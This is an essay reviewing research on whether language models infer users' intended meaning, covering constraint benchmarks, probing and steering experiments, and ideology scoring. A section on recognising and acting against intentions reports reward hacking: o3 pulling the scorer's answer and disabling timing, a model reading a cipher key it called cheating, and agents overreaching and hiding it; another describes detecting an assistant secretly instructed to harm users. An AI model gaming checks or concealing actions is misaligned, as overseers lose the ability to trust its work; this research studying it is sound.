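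A right answer is also weak evidence that a model inferred the intended meaning. In a preliminary run, Perplexity's model Sonar chose to drive, explaining that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave much the same explanation but chose to walk.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 prompts to measure how common such failures are. Each basic scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated constraint. The constraint might be that an object has to be at the destination, that a shop doesn't offer the service, or that the proposed means can't do the job. On the 142 basic prompts where a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They were right 61.5% of the time when an object had to be present, and 82 to 93% of the time for the other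 kinds of constraint.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, it rose from 70.0% with a strong cue (such as "literally 50 meters") to 84.3% with a weak one ("about 2 miles"). The constraint was the same in every version, so a model that had fully taken it into account should have done equally well with either cue.

### Scoring the same scenario with the constraint removed

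A model could answer the car-wash question correctly because it infers that the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving, which seems the safer answer. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues changed the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which someone can do on foot. A model that infers whether the car is needed should now change its answer, while a model that tends to recommend driving would still recommend it.

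Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the cautious action (here, driving) when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ the probability that it does so when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 0$, so its selectivity is $S = 1$. A model that always outputs "drive" gets a perfect score on the original questions, but its selectivity is $1 - 1 = 0$.

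For a controlled test, they wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by one small edit, such as replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Five people judged every version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed which action was best. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The last column of the table gives $p_A$ for the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be present.

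| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $p_A$, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
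| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 91.6% of the time when the constraint applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was $0.916 - 0.306 = 0.610$. Its accuracy across both versions was $(0.916 + 0.694)/2 = 0.805$. Testing only the versions with a constraint would have overstated the accuracy of all ten models, including GPT-5.4's by 11 percentage points, and would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth.

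Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is clearly true of GPT-5.4, which missed more than half of the cases where an object had to be present. It is less true of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got essentially all of those cases right, though they may have seen discussions of the viral question in training. In nearly all of their remaining errors, these two models applied a constraint that wasn't there. These results are for the versions available in July 2026, and later models may well do better.

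Excessive caution is often the less harmful mistake. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, whereas walking to have a car washed achieves nothing, so an unsure model might sensibly lean towards driving. But the edits were meant to leave little room for doubt, and people chose the cautious action in only 9.8% of the versions without a constraint. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

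The political scientist could use the same design. She could take a populist speech, remove the passages that set the people against a corrupt elite, and keep the promises of tax cuts. If the model's score hardly changed, the model would be measuring something other than what she meant.

### How distance and purpose combine

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

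$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log p(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

A positive $s$ favours walking and a negative $s$ favours driving. For a trip to a coffee shop, $s$ should start positive and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance.

Instead, the two curves had much the same shape. The car-wash curve was roughly the coffee-shop curve moved down by a constant:

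$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The correlation between them was at least 0.80 in every model, and the shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, $s$ was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so walking was still more than 100 times as probable as driving even for the car wash. The model did switch to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash, at 2 kilometres instead of 5.

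Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its shift was −2.5, slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B's −2.9. It got the answer right because it had little preference for walking to begin with: $s$ was only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. It did poorly in other tests, choosing to drive in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs and answering correctly on only 31.7% of the prompts in the 500-prompt set where an object had to be present.

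Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but doesn't determine it. The additive pattern isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning, since independent pieces of evidence also add up under Bayes' rule when probabilities are written as log odds. But the constraint shifts the decision far too little, because a short distance shouldn't matter at all if walking leaves the car at home. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the curves may be a poor guide to what they would do if they could reason first.

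Asking models to think more didn't help much on the 100 pairs, however. The test covered four models and three prompts, which told the models to think step by step, list the conditions for success or break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of just 0.04. Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's strict score (all ten answers correct) on the 500 prompts from 65.8% to 74.8%, but it lowered the same model's selectivity on the pairs by 0.04 because the model found more constraints that didn't apply.

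Models that tended to miss the constraint did better when the prompt stated it. For example, adding a clause saying that the couch was too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. So in at least some of its failures, the model could have used the missing fact but didn't supply it on its own.

### When to guess and when to ask

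Someone who isn't sure what a request means can also ask. Asking is more useful when the speaker tends to leave out things that matter than when they leave out only what is obvious. In the building game by Bila and colleagues, a model takes instructions from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia omits a colour or number only when the previous step supplies it. Literal Lisa also omits colours and numbers, but the natural guess is wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, which are always reliable. After every attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker intended.

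A good listener should keep trusting what Lisa says but be less confident when guessing what she leaves out. In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. When the instructions were complete, all three models were confident with both speakers. When they were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 points lower. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also stopped making the natural guess in some cases where it was likely to be wrong, while Claude kept making it.

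The second experiment replaced the ratings with the option to ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. If a guess is right with probability $p$, it earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average. A question that leads to a correct structure earns 5 points, so asking is better whenever $p$ is below 0.75. With Pia, the natural guess is always right, so asking earns 5 points fewer than guessing. With Lisa, that guess is right a third of the time, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average. A model that had worked out the difference between Pia and Lisa should ask Lisa about nearly all of her 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

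| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models did this. Gemini asked about almost every gap, regardless of who had left it. GPT-5.1 rarely asked, even though it had adjusted its confidence the most in the first experiment. The price of a question did affect how often the models asked, since they asked about nearly every incomplete instruction in a pilot where questions were free, but they didn't adjust much to the person they were dealing with.

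People adjusted somewhat more. In a version where questions got no reply, half of the participants asked at least one, and they did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The other half never asked. GPT-5.1 was also reluctant to ask, but people had nothing to gain from asking.

It appears that GPT-5.1 could tell that Lisa's omissions were risky but didn't use this to decide when to ask questions. That would be a case of claim (b) without claim (c), at least for one kind of decision. The evidence is indirect, because the confidence ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, and the request for a rating may itself have prompted the model to consider how reliable the speaker was. When the models described the two speakers afterwards, they wrongly said that Lisa left out more than Pia, so they had noticed a difference but misidentified it.

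One possible remedy is to make a model write down what the user might want before it does anything else. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step to a program that answers questions about characters in a simulated town. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. The model lists such possibilities and scores how far they go beyond the literal question. A higher score lets the program look up more hidden information, such as whether Lin Wei is busy.

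On 100 questions, the average score for covering the unstated need rose from 0.733 to 0.804, with GPT-4o-mini as both the model and the judge. The score rose to 0.827 when the program used the model's estimate only to limit the number of look-ups and ignored its suggestions about what to look up. In a smaller comparison, human raters saw no clear overall benefit and gave the longer answers lower marks for factual accuracy. Inferring the need first seems to have helped mainly by making the program check for hidden information when it otherwise wouldn't have.

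### Different routes to the same answer

A model that passes these tests might be estimating what the speaker wants or relying on simpler cues. When a father says "it is so pleasant here" in a story about children fighting in a car, the clash between the cheerful remark and the unpleasant scene is enough to suggest irony. Hu and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by scrambling the word order in their stories. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, apart from metaphor, which suggests that individual words were often enough. But GPT-4 later succeeded in restoring scrambled sentences, which shows that scrambling doesn't always stop a model from recovering the original story.

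They also note that their results fit Andreas's proposal that models infer something like the mental states of the people in a text. They did not design their tests to distinguish this proposal from the simpler explanation.

Paired scoring is stricter because no fixed habit can pass it. A model could still pass the couch-and-lamp pair by having learned that people move couches by vehicle and carry lamps by hand, without estimating what this particular person is trying to do. Researchers can rule out more shortcuts by adding pairs, but not a shortcut that always gives the intended answer. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence for claim (a), that the output fits what the prompter meant, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model arrived at that output.

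## The sender's intention inside the model

A correct reply doesn't show how a model arrived at it, so researchers have also looked for the sender's intention in the model's activations. Kwon used a probe to look for the intention behind the birdhouse messages, then checked whether the models' replies followed the intention the probe had found. In half of the models, the replies often didn't follow it.

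### Different openings, the same ending

Kwon wrote two messages about each of 60 things that people might make, such as a birdhouse or a short story. In one message the sender starts by saying they are proud of the thing, and in the other by asking for bluntness about its flaws. Both messages end with the same text, in which the sender presents the thing and says that it works now.

The probe receives the activations at the last position before the reply. Because the endings are identical, any difference there must have been carried forward from the opening. A probe could still succeed by learning that a word like "blunt" goes with criticism. To prevent this, Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for every pair. Trained and tested the same way, the classifier that had only word counts scored no higher than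 0.48 on any of the six models.

The probe scored 1.00 on all six instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. In Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.74 at layer 6 and reached 1.00 only at layer 24 of 36. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, a probe scored 1.00 at layer 6. The slower rise suggests that the model computes the distinction over many layers.

The probe also scored 0.99 on the base versions of two of the models. This supports Andreas's claim C1, because training on text alone produced the distinction. It also fits OpenAI's suggestion that instruction tuning mostly brings out what a base model can already do.

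Word counts are a weak baseline, however, because a word counter can't tell that "flaws" and "criticism" are related, so it almost inevitably fails on new wordings. A language model does capture such relations. The probe might therefore detect that an opening is about criticism, or that it contains an instruction, even if the model has no estimate of what the sender wants. Kwon tested whether the probe was only detecting an instruction by putting a request in both openings, for example a request for criticism in one and a request to just celebrate in the other. The probe still scored 0.90 to 1.00 at the depths tested in four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts. But these requests also differ in topic, so the probe might still be detecting that an opening is about criticism.

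### Wishes the sender doesn't state

The opening of these messages more or less states the wish, so a model could get it from the literal meaning. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which the sender gives only background. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests a wish for appreciation, and a piece for a portfolio suggests a wish for scrutiny. In this version, the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 on the six models and 0.93 on a seventh, which has 32 billion parameters. Word counts scored 0.65, because messages about birthdays and portfolios use different words.

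Birthdays are also a warmer topic than portfolios, so the probe might be detecting warmth. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B; guessing would score 0.50. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave scores of 0.75 to 0.80. This is reasonable evidence that the probe detects more than warmth in Qwen, but the evidence for Llama is weaker.

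Another test used prompts in which people describe a problem and want either sympathy or a solution, again without saying which. The probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, while word counts scored 0.57. So the result isn't specific to the birdhouse example, though it is weaker when the wish is unstated and hard to guess from the vocabulary.

Nobody sent these messages, and Kwon decided which wish went with each background. The choices are sensible, but someone who has just finished a portfolio may be hoping for congratulations instead. The probe shows that models distinguish situations in which people typically want different things. It can't show that a model has worked out what an unusual sender wants, and if two senders type the same text, no probe could tell them apart.

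### Replies that don't follow the wish

Kwon counted a reply as respecting a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. The table gives the share of replies that did so, with and without steering, for the 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
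| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe was equally accurate on all six models, so its accuracy doesn't predict which of them would act on the wish. Size doesn't fully explain the difference either. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, did best, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the wish 78% of the time.

Replies were scored by checking them for phrases that offer feedback. Kwon and two other people also judged 60 of the replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and the phrase-based scores matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. By their verdict, steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that respected the sender's wish from 71% to 100%. Some of the failures seem minor, though. In one, the model offered to read the sender's short story and give feedback on it. The message didn't include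 the story, so offering to read it was natural.

The three models at the top of the table did take the opening into account. They offered feedback in 35 to 43% of their replies to people who wanted recognition, compared with 63 to 80% of their replies to messages that asked for criticism. They still often gave feedback to people who wanted recognition, seemingly out of a general habit of offering help. The probe results suggest that in most of these cases the models had worked out what the sender wanted, so scoring only the replies would have overstated how often they failed to do so.

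### Finding a direction that changes the reply

A common way to get a steering direction is to average the activations for each kind of message and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{recognise}} - \bar{h}_{\text{evaluate}}$$

This didn't work at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe was already perfect, and adding more of $v$ tended to produce more unrequested feedback. Kwon's explanation is that $v$ contains every average difference between the two sets of activations, and the activations for people who want recognition also reflect the model's tendency to offer feedback. Adding $v$ would then strengthen that tendency along with the model's representation of the wish for recognition.

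Kwon had more success with the weights of the probe, $w$. A probe of this kind estimates the probability that the sender wants recognition as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activations, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ to tell the two kinds of message apart, so it can give little weight to features that vary a lot without helping to do so. Steering then changes the activations to

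$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $n$ is the average size of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At layer 30, a strength of 0.5 raised the share of replies that respected the wish from 65% to 82%, and a strength of 1 raised it to 98%. At 1.5, the replies stopped making sense.

Kwon had changed both the direction and the layer, and acknowledges not having separated their effects. In a later test at several layers, steering at layer 24, apparently with the probe's weights, left the share at 67%, whereas steering at layer 28 brought it to 100%. So the choice of layer seems to matter a great deal, and the difference of means might also have worked at a later layer.

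The results also show that the wish was decodable at earlier layers than those where steering could make the reply follow it. We would expect this order if the model first infers the wish and later fails to use it. But Kwon notes that the same order is common for features that models do act on, so it may only reflect how steering works.

Any large disturbance might change a model's replies, so Kwon compared the chosen direction with 48 random ones of the same size. Kwon counted the replies, out of 24, that offered feedback when the model was steered towards evaluation, and subtracted the number that did so when it was steered towards recognition. For Qwen2.5-3B the difference was 17 − 3 = 14. No random direction did as well, but the best reached 13, which is uncomfortably close. For the messages about a difficulty, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one, and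 Kwon reports that attempt as a failure.

Steering could also override an explicit request. When Kwon steered the models towards recognition on the messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models. In Llama it fell from 68% to 42%.

Kwon argues that steering replaces the model's estimate of what the sender wants, and that the reply then follows the new estimate. This would also explain the lost criticism. The result could also mean that steering turns feedback off regardless of what the sender wants. Kwon argues against this because a direction fitted to whether the replies offered feedback was nearly at right angles to the steering direction (their cosine was 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction). However, the feedback direction was fitted to few and unevenly divided replies,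 so the angle isn't strong evidence on its own.

Even on the more favourable reading, it is unclear whether an unsteered model uses the same information when it does respect a wish. A better test would remove the information and see whether the replies to the two kinds of message became more alike. So the evidence here is stronger for claim (b) than for claim (c).

An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted also raised Qwen2.5-3B's share, to 93%, nearly as high as steering did. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share from 65% to 45%, apparently because the model treated the instruction as an invitation to help.

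The results so far cover a few contrasts, written mostly from templates, and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Kwon did not steer the largest of these models. Outsiders can't repeat the test on companies' strongest models because the companies don't give them access to the activations.

### Probes for who the user is

Researchers looked for a user's traits inside language models before they looked for the user's intentions. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time after the researchers added a prompt asking the model about the user. They took this as a sign that the model forms an internal representation of the user.

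Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this the text alone could explain. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters scored 92 to 98% on the same conversations. Garg calls such a score the floor and compares a probe with it using

$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F},$$

where $R$ is the probe's score, $F$ is the floor and $C$ is the ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input. For gender, the probe scored 0.94 against a floor of 0.92. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is about a quarter. For education, the probe scored slightly below the floor, so $U$ was negative.

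The model may still have a picture of its users. Chen and colleagues used conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself played people of a given age or gender, so the text revealed these traits by design. When the wording reveals a trait, a high probe score is not evidence for or against the model having such a picture.

Kwon's figures are much higher on this measure. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 1 for the stated wishes and 0.63 to 0.86 for the implied ones. The two floors aren't quite comparable, because Kwon tested on new wordings. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on another's, the floor for user attributes fell to 76–90%. Some of the original floor therefore came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

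Later studies have compared what models encode about users with how the models respond. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined whether models respond to signs of a writer's gender. A probe could detect the gender of the name at the end of a message with an accuracy of up to 0.72, but changing the name had no effect on the output. A writing style associated with one gender could be detected with an accuracy above 0.97, and it did change the output. So a model can encode information about its user that doesn't affect its output, even when a related cue does.

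*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely state that inference. Asking a model about its user may therefore miss much of what it has inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to describe a model's beliefs about its user from the model's activations, and this worked better than asking the model directly.

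### Hidden aims that a direct question misses

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) found a similar difference for the intention behind a text. An assistant based on the open model Olmo 3 7B answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. In one condition, a hidden instruction gave the assistant a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do so. The other condition had no such instruction. After Amram filtered out anything suspicious, the two sets of answers looked equally harmless.

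Amram then had the base model from the same family calculate how probable each answer was after two different introductions. One described an assistant with a secret wish to harm the user, and the other described an ordinary assistant. The score for an answer $x$ to a question $q$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{harmful}, q) - \log P(x \mid \text{ordinary}, q).$$

This is the evidence needed to compare two possible intentions using Bayes' rule, as in Andreas's account of how a predictor might infer what a writer wants. A single answer can be weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The total ranked a set from the secretly harmful assistant above a set from the ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram showed the assistant the two possible instructions and asked which had produced each answer, it scored 36%, and GPT-4.1 scored 48%.

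The base model may partly have detected that the assistant had special instructions of some kind. An introduction that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention worked just as well, and it also picked out answers from an assistant instructed to love owls. But the base model was also sensitive to the aim, since it could distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship (88%).

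The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and a list of candidate aims to choose from. The writers were also models, and their aims came from an instruction. Still, the result suggests that if the political scientist asked a model what a speaker was trying to achieve, a poor answer wouldn't prove that the model's probabilities contained no information about the speaker's aim.

### Recognising an intention and acting against it

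A model sometimes does something other than what the user wanted, then correctly identifies what the user wanted when asked. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step needed to time the program properly. METR then asked the model ten times whether what it had planned or done would "adhere to the user's intention in this task", and it answered "no" each time.

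Those ten answers all concern one plan, and a question like that can itself suggest that something is wrong. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also thinks models may treat such tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. People tried the same tasks with money at stake, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

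Stating the intention more clearly hardly reduced hacking. METR added different instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate was 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. It was 70% in the other two versions, including one in which METR told o3 that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be chance.

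A later example doesn't rely on questioning the model afterwards. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small model trained to carry out tasks on a computer. It was supposed to break a cipher by analysing it, but it read the secret key directly. In its reasoning before submitting, it called this cheating and wrote that it needed to fix it. It then reasoned that the task didn't prohibit access to the key and submitted the solution anyway, which scored zero. The model had correctly described the intended meaning of the task but then acted on the literal one.

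Newer and more capable models do similar things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, clearly acted against the user's intention. METR believes most of the 24 cases from public documents happened during real use. METR picked cases that it found or thought interesting, so the list doesn't show how common such cases are. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often.

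In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent went beyond what the user wanted and did something to hide it. To hide the right thing, an agent needs some estimate of what the user would object to. If the agents used such an estimate, information about the user's intention influenced the output, so (b) and (c) both held even though the output was not what the user meant.

A model may also fail to act on what it encodes for more ordinary reasons. *ASA* (2026) found that a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a request required a software tool, but the model didn't reliably call the tool, which required producing text in an exact format. In games of strategy, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that information about the hidden state of the game could still be decoded from the layers where the model formed its action, but the model made poor use of it.

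These gaps need different remedies. An explicit instruction closed most of the gap in Kwon's small Qwen model, which suggests that the model already encoded the user's wish and mainly needed stronger prompting to act on it. But telling o3 to use the intended methods had almost no effect. METR suspects that o3's training had rewarded high scores in similar tasks, however the model got them. If so, a better estimate of what the user meant wouldn't have changed what o3 did.

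## Asking a model to score political ideology

Social scientists depend on a model's interpretation whenever they ask it to score something they haven't defined. For example, people use "left" and "right" in many ways and rarely say which they mean. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked models in plain English to place US senators on a left/right scale. They had started the project to show a colleague that it was a terrible idea, but the scores were sensible. They suggest this works because the model infers what the person asking means, as Andreas proposed.

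### Measuring something with hundreds of definitions

O'Hagan and Schein note that the political scientist John Gerring catalogued hundreds of definitions of "ideology". They think there are so many because the word comes up in many different conversations. Two people discussing a politician can use examples and rewording to work out what they mean by "left-wing" well enough to carry on, without agreeing on a definition.

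Quantitative researchers usually get around this by inferring positions from behaviour. The most widely used method for the US Congress, DW-NOMINATE, uses recorded votes. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) describes its main assumption that a vote depends only on how far the legislator's position (the "ideal point") is from the policies that a Yea and a Nay represent. Suppose passing a bill would put policy at −0.2 and rejecting it would leave policy at 0.4. A senator at −0.6 is 0.4 away from the bill and 1.0 away from the alternative, so will probably vote for it. Nobody knows these positions in advance, so the method estimates the positions of legislators and bills that best explain all the votes together. Researchers usually interpret the main dimension as running from liberal to conservative.

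### Scores for the whole Senate

O'Hagan and Schein gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators in the 114th Congress (2015–2017), plus Barack Obama, and asked it to score each person on a left/right spectrum, with negative numbers for the left. They didn't define the terms or give the scale's endpoints. They told the model that the task was subjective and only for research, because otherwise it often refused.

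The model scored everyone in one reply, so each score could serve as a reference point for the next. To keep the order of names from biasing the results, O'Hagan and Schein repeated the request 1,000 times with the list shuffled. Some replies used a range of about −5 to 5 and others −10 to 10, so they converted each score $x$ to

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that reply. A senator's final score was the average of these values.

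The final scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, 0.94 with scores based on campaign donations, and 0.88 with scores based on the words in senators' speeches and tweets. These figures make the scores look better than they are, because the two parties are so far apart that knowing each senator's party is nearly enough to produce correlations this high. Suppose two equally large parties have average positions of −0.4 and 0.4, and the standard deviation within each is 0.15. The gap between the parties then accounts for 0.16 of a total variance of 0.1825. A measure that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.16/0.1825} \approx 0.94$ with the true positions.

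Within parties, the model's scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.83 for one party and 0.72 for the other. These correlations are still good for such a simple request, but the scores account for only about 70% and 50% of the variation among senators in the two parties, respectively.

A newer model has the same problem. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate the positions of 225 members of Switzerland's National Council. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with a ranking based on votes. Giving every member their party's average score did better, correlating at 0.97 with less than half the average error (0.30 compared with 0.75). The comparison somewhat favors the party averages, since they came from the votes themselves, but it shows that a correlation above 0.9 doesn't require knowing anything about individual politicians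 beyond their party.

Within a party, a low correlation between a model's scores and an established measure doesn't necessarily mean the model's scores are wrong, because the established measures also disagree with each other. Among Democratic House candidates, *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* finds essentially no relationship between donation-based scores and the other measures it compares.

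### Whether the model repeats a known ranking

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so a model could have learned them in training. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, found good evidence that more than copying is involved. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 to compare all 5,151 possible pairs of senators from the 116th Congress "based on past voting records and statements", and did this three times. For most pairs, the question was which senator was more liberal. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each senator a position $\lambda$ such that

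$$P(i \text{ is judged more conservative than } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}.$$

If two senators are 1 unit apart, the model should name the one further right as more conservative 73% of the time. At 3 units, it should do so 95% of the time.

The resulting scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Where the two differ, ChatGPT's scale sometimes seems more accurate. DW-NOMINATE places Senator Bernie Sanders nearer the centre because he occasionally votes against the Democrats, but ChatGPT's answers put him at the liberal end, as did political activists in a survey. Wu and colleagues also made a scale of support for gun control, which placed Sanders in the middle of the Democrats. That scale helped predict which Republicans would vote for a gun-control law in 2022, although the model's training data ended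 in September 2021.

So the model wasn't just repeating DW-NOMINATE, but it may have been repeating politicians' reputations. After controlling for the other measures, ChatGPT's ideology scale had a partial correlation of 0.62 with activists' perceptions and 0.44 with DW-NOMINATE, even though the prompt mentioned voting records. O'Hagan and Schein call models "Zeitgeist machines" because they think the scores reflect what the public believes about a politician. If they are right, the scores suit a researcher who means reputation by "ideology" but measure the wrong thing for one who means voting behaviour. Repeating the request won't reveal this problem, because the scores barely change. Wu and colleagues' three repetitions had correlations of at least 0.997 with each other.

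When Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of two Republicans was more liberal, it often replied that neither was, because both were conservative. They had to ask which one was more conservative instead. A person who realised that the question was meant to produce a ranking would probably have answered either version.

### Dinner-table politics and a suspicious playlist

O'Hagan and Schein wrote their own test material so that the models couldn't have memorised it. In one set of scenes, a student called Kyle tells his parents about a new community garden, and one parent mutters something like "these people". In one version, the parent explains, "I go to work everyday, and this is what I see", which sounds conservative. In another, the parent says that people used to sleep on the lot and now can't because someone wanted to grow heirloom tomatoes, which sounds left-wing. GPT-4 scored 24 versions,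 and its scores closely matched O'Hagan and Schein's own impressions.

No single word reveals the character's politics, so this is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could work them out from indirect hints. But the scenes rely on common stereotypes, which a model could have learned from other stories, and only the two people who wrote the scenes judged the scores.

Another test used the number 1488, a neo-Nazi code. O'Hagan and Schein wrote three tweets containing a number $n$, such as one about a playlist of $n$ songs for a march, and tried every $n$ from 1480 to 1490. At 1488, GPT-3.5's scores changed sharply for two of the tweets, and for all three when the prompt asked for reasoning first. GPT-4 mentioned the code in its explanations but was less likely to change the score, because the writer might not have intended the reference. That seems a better way to interpret the tweet. Someone could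 have exactly 1,488 songs by coincidence, so the score should depend on how likely it is that the writer meant the number as a code.

They also had GPT-3.5 score 250 real tweets by each senator and compared the averages with the scores it had given to the senators' names. With the best prompt the correlation was 0.94, but again this was mostly due to party. Among Republicans the correlation was 0.29 when the model scored every tweet, 0.0 when it first set aside tweets that weren't ideological, and 0.47 when it also had to reason before answering.

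These tests mainly measure whether a model understands the text it is scoring, and are weaker evidence of whether it understands what the researcher means by "left" and "right".

### One politician, several clusters of scores

Changing the name of the scale gives more direct evidence. "Liberal/conservative" produced almost the same scores as "left/right", as we would expect if the model took both in their usual American sense. But with "authoritarian–libertarian", the scores for a single politician often fell into several separate clusters. The clusters often disappeared when O'Hagan and Schein used a longer prompt that explained the term informally. They interpret this as the model becoming less uncertain about what they meant.

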